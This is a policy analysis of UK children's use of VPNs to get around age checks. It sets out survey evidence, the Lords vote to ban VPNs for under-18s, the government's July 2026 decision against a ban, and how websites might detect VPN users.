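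Parents often help children use VPNs. In BMG's survey, 22% of the children who had used a VPN had a parent's help in setting it up, and 18% used one that was already running at home. For 43% of current users, a parent paid for the VPN. Older children who had used a VPN were more likely to have set it up alone, with 46% of 16- and 17-year-olds having done so compared with 24% of those aged 11 and 12.

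### Why children use them

Privacy is the most common reason for using a VPN in every survey that reports reasons. Childnet, which let children choose several answers, found that 38% of child users wanted to stay safe online and protect their privacy, 35% wanted to protect their data on public Wi-Fi, and 30% wanted to watch programmes or sport not available in the UK. Only 10% said they used a VPN to look at things they were not supposed to see at their age, although 16% used one to get around parental controls and 16% to get around school blocks.

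A boy who says he wants to keep his activity private may mean private from advertisers or from his parents. Children may also give a respectable reason instead of their real one, even in an anonymous survey.

Estimates of how many children use VPNs to get past age limits vary widely. VPN Trust cites Internet Matters' finding that just over 1% of all children had used one to reach restricted content, and Childnet polling that put the figure at about 2%. Ofcom found that 5% of 11- to 17-year-olds had used one in the past six months to see content meant for older people or use age-restricted features. The highest figure is from BMG, which found that 10% of all children had at some time got past an age check with settings or tools that made them seem to be in another country.

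BMG chose that wording to avoid teaching children the trick, but the 10% includes some who had only changed the region setting on a device or app. Of those who described their method in their own words, 60% had used a VPN. If the rest were similar, about 6% of 11- to 17-year-olds would have used a VPN to get past an age check, which is close to Ofcom's figure. The UK has about 5.6 million children of those ages, so 5% or 6% would be around 300,000.

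Children aged 13 to 15 were the most likely to change their apparent location, at 13%, and the social media ban will cover all of them. When BMG asked what they had been trying to reach, about a third cited online games, and similar shares cited adult content, restricted features such as livestreaming, and messaging apps. Chatbots did not feature in the results. Children have had little reason to use a VPN for chatbots, since the planned British limits are not yet in force.

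### The jump in July 2025

VPN use rose sharply when age checks for pornography and other harmful content began on 25 July 2025. Ofcom initially estimated that daily users rose from about 650,000 to a peak of over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November, The Independent reported. On those figures, most of the increase looked temporary.

Ofcom has since changed its data supplier and revised its conclusion. It now estimates that the UK had 1.2 million daily users of VPN apps on phones and tablets before 25 July and 2.2 million afterwards, and says use has stayed at the higher level. The figures do not include users' ages, so they cannot show how many of the extra million were children.

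Childnet concluded that the spike was "not attributable to children", but its evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. Of the children who had used a VPN, 23% said in November 2025 that they had started in the last three months and 21% that they had started a year ago. Childnet treated these shares as similar, but "a year ago" probably covers more than three months, so similar numbers of new users would mean that children were taking up VPNs faster after July. Among 11- to 14-year-olds, 27% had started in the last three months and 15% in the last six. Childnet warned that the groups were small and called for more research.

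In BMG's later survey, 29% of children who had used a VPN, or about 420,000 children, said they had started between 7 and 12 months earlier, a period that includes July 2025. About a third of child users open a VPN every day or almost every day, so these new users would account for about 140,000 of the extra million daily users, or one in seven. This estimate is rough because children may misremember when they started, and those who already had a VPN may have used it more. Even if all 420,000 had used one every day, they would account for less than half the rise.

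In October 2025, 4% of parents told Ofcom that their child had started using a VPN in the previous three months, and 3% said their child was using one more often. Children seem to have contributed to the jump in VPN use, but adults who did not want to show their face or passport to a pornography site probably contributed much more.

### The Lords vote for a ban

England's Children's Commissioner, Dame Rachel de Souza, called for action within a month of the new checks. She wanted the government to make VPN providers use highly effective age assurance to stop under-18s from getting around the rules, according to Jain's *UK Children's Commissioner Calls for VPN Age Checks* (2025). She calls VPNs "absolutely a loophole" in IBTimes UK's *Dame Rachel de Souza Blames VPNs*.

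Ministers did not take up her idea. They warned that platforms could face large fines if they deliberately targeted British children and promoted VPNs to them, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Monitoring UK VPN Use Due to Circumvention of Online Safety Act* (2025). The warning covered websites that told children how to avoid their age checks, but not VPN companies that simply sold to children.

On 21 January 2026, Lord Nash moved amendment 92 to the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill in the House of Lords, headed "Action to prohibit the provision of VPN services to children in the United Kingdom". UK Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) records that peers passed it by 207 votes to 159, defeating the government. Conservatives cast 175 of the votes in favour, but the amendment also had Liberal Democrat and independent sponsors.

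The central duty, quoted in Tom's Guide's *UK Lords vote to ban VPNs for children*, would have required ministers to make "regulations which prohibit the provision to UK children of a Relevant VPN Service" within 12 months of the Act passing. The ban would have covered everyone under 18, according to ISPreview's *House of Lords Votes to Ban UK Children from Using Internet VPNs* (2026). It would have applied to companies that supply VPNs, and they would have needed to find out which customers were children in order to refuse them.

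In February, less than four weeks after the vote, Starmer's government promised to consult on limits. MPs rejected the Lords' ban on 9 March, when Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill* (2026) shows the Commons considering the Lords' changes to the bill. The two Houses continued to argue over other parts of the bill. On 20 April, Baroness Smith of Malvern asked the Lords, on the government's behalf, to accept the power over children's access that became section 214A of the Online Safety Act, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

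Ministers have said their new powers cover VPNs, so they can still introduce a ban like Lord Nash's, but his amendment would have required them to do it within a year.

### The case for an age limit

Supporters argue that Parliament has required companies to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material, but that a child can get around this in a couple of minutes with a free app. Of the children who had used location-changing tools to get past a check, 64% told BMG it was easy. Better age checks will not help if the child appears to be abroad and the website never runs one.

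Children who use VPNs are also more likely to get past age checks, and to see harmful content after doing so. In BMG's survey, 56% of those who had used a VPN had got past some kind of age check, compared with 33% of those who had not. Among children who had got past a check, 67% of current VPN users had then seen harmful content, compared with 43% of those who had never used a VPN. BMG found that age differences did not fully explain either gap.

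These figures suggest that VPN users include many of the children it is most important for age checks to stop. They do not show that VPNs cause the harm, because a 14-year-old determined to see adult content has more reason to install a VPN and might find the content without one.

An age limit on VPNs would have public support. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, most British adults favoured a ban for under-18s, while 20% thought under-18s should still be able to use them (Brown, 2025, *VPN ban for all under-18s has support from majority of Brits*). People can support a ban and still dislike having to show a VPN company their own passport.

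Demand for VPNs may also grow if Britain enforces its social media ban better than Australia has, because more children will then need a way around it.

### The case against

The UK government published the main objections in its July response. Kape Technologies, which owns ExpressVPN and other VPN brands, said compulsory checks would be expensive, create new security weaknesses and "affect the privacy of millions of legitimate adult users". TechUK, which represents technology companies, warned about privacy and civil liberties and said children should not be put off "legitimate security tools".

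Both organisations represent businesses that would bear the costs, but their point about privacy is sound. Many people use a VPN so that fewer companies know who they are and what they do online. If a customer has to give the VPN company an identity document, the company can link her name to her browsing unless it keeps the two apart. A bank or digital ID service could reduce this risk by confirming only that she is over 18, but she would have to trust that the system worked as promised.

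The NSPCC doesn't sell VPNs and has campaigned for years for stricter online safety laws, so its opposition carries more weight. It told the consultation that VPNs protect children's personal information and that a ban would remove this protection "without making children meaningfully safer". It advises parents to ask children why they use a VPN, check devices for VPN apps and include VPNs in the family's rules on technology (NSPCC).

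Other respondents said restricting children's use of VPNs could do most harm to LGBT+ young people and those living with domestic abuse. A gay teenager may not want his father to see which support sites he has visited on the home broadband. A girl whose family has fled a violent man may need to hide her location. Either might find it hard to ask a parent for consent or a document.

An age limit might also push children towards worse VPNs. Among current users, 36% told BMG that their VPN was free, as did 64% of children who had set one up themselves. Some free services cover their costs by showing adverts or selling data about their users. British rules would be easiest to enforce against well-known paid brands, whose young users are more likely to have a parent paying. The children most determined to avoid checks could move to an obscure free app run from abroad.

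The main weakness of an age limit is that it would burden many people who don't use VPNs to get past age checks. By the figures above, perhaps 300,000 children have used a VPN for that purpose. More than a million other children have used one only for other reasons, as do most of the adults among the 2.2 million daily users. Many of the 300,000 could instead use a false birthdate or a borrowed account, both of which are more common ways around a check than a VPN.

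### What the government decided in July

On 15 July 2026 the government wrote, "We will not ban or age-gate VPNs." It cited the risks to privacy and security, the effect on businesses and legitimate users, and the danger that children would move to riskier services. It also pointed out that children more often get past age checks by simpler means.

The consultation gave ministers only limited support for this. In the full survey, 38% of respondents said the government's first priority for reducing circumvention should be more education for children, and 34% chose restricting children's access to VPNs. Respondents chose to take part, so a four-point gap is weak evidence of what the country thinks. They also had to pick one priority, so those who chose education may have wanted restrictions as well. When the government explained its decision, it gave no figure for the more direct question of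 whether everyone should go through age checks to use a VPN.

The government also used its evidence selectively. It cited Childnet's polling to show that children mostly use VPNs for privacy, but did not mention a survey it had commissioned from BMG, which came out the day before. BMG also found that privacy was the most common reason, but it found that one child in ten had got past an age check by appearing to be in another country.

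In place of a limit, the government announced five things:

- Services that the rules cover must take "robust steps" to prevent, detect and respond to circumvention by children.
- Ofcom will research what more those services can do, including how they can detect VPN traffic.
- Ministers will ask VPN companies to make their products safer and harder for children to get without a parent's consent.
- Parents will get practical guidance on how VPNs work, how to find out whether one is on a device at home, and how it affects their children's protections.
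- The government will publish an update within a year of the social media restrictions taking effect, and will act if circumvention becomes a serious problem that companies are not dealing with.

The request to VPN companies could achieve very little, because it is voluntary and a provider that does not check ages cannot tell when it needs a parent's consent. App stores may be able to get that consent instead. On a phone that a parent has set up for a child, the store can send the parent a request to approve each new app, and two-thirds of the children who use VPNs do so on a phone. A VPN company could give its app an age rating that triggers such a request, without checking any adult's age. That would not stop a child whose phone account lists his age as 25, or one who uses a VPN in a laptop browser.

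Guidance could help parents who don't realise that a VPN is in use at home. BMG found that in 9% of households, the child had used a VPN but the parent reported none. Some parents may also have installed a VPN for security without realising that it can switch off British protections for the whole family. If the router sends all traffic through a server abroad, websites may treat a 10-year-old's tablet as if it were in another country.

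### What websites can detect, and whom they might block by mistake

The government admitted that detecting VPNs is "technically challenging". The simplest method is to compare a visitor's IP address with lists of addresses that belong to VPN companies and data centres, since few people browse the web from a data centre. Hundreds of people using one address at the same time is another sign of a VPN. VPN companies respond by changing their addresses, and some offer addresses that look like those of ordinary homes.

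A company can also look for details that conflict with a visitor's apparent location. A visitor with a Dutch IP address, a phone set to British time and a British app store account may well be in Britain. An account used from Leeds for two years that now appears in Amsterdam every evening after school is even more suspicious. These checks work best on accounts with a history. They are of little use for a chatbot that people can use without signing in, and they require the company to collect more information about everyone.

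Detecting a VPN shows that a visitor's location is uncertain, but not whether the visitor is British, a child, or trying to get around the rules. The visitor could be a nurse in Madrid whose employer requires a VPN, or a British journalist protecting a source.

By a rough calculation, a website that blocked every British VPN user would turn away about four adults for each child. BMG's figures suggest that about 500,000 British children aged 11 to 17 use a VPN every day or almost every day, which is about a fifth of all daily users if Ofcom's figure of 2.2 million is right. Most of the blocked children would not have been avoiding an age check. The ratio would vary a great deal between websites.

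Companies can avoid most of this harm by asking VPN users for proof of age instead of blocking them. Adults can then still use the service, and a 15-year-old gains nothing by appearing to connect from the Netherlands. Some adults abroad would face a check that their own country does not require, and some people who use a VPN for privacy would refuse it.

Chatbot companies could take an even milder approach and give VPN users the children's version until they prove they are adults. Most adults would probably accept this to protect their privacy.

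Children's answers suggest that pressure on websites could work. BMG asked children who had got past a check what would make them less likely to do it again. The most common answers were checks that were harder to beat (44%), the risk of a permanent ban from the service (40%) and a message to their parents (39%), all of which the website or app could introduce. Only 12% said nothing would put them off, though children may overstate how easily they would give up.

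The social media ban is due to start on 26 May 2027, so the government's update on circumvention should appear by late May 2028. Ofcom has already published two rounds of data on children's VPN use, which will give ministers a pre-ban baseline. If the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who disguise their location rises well above 13% even though platforms are checking the ages of VPN users, the case for restricting VPNs will be much stronger. If platforms are still letting VPN users in without checking their ages, ministers should first enforce the rules against the platforms.
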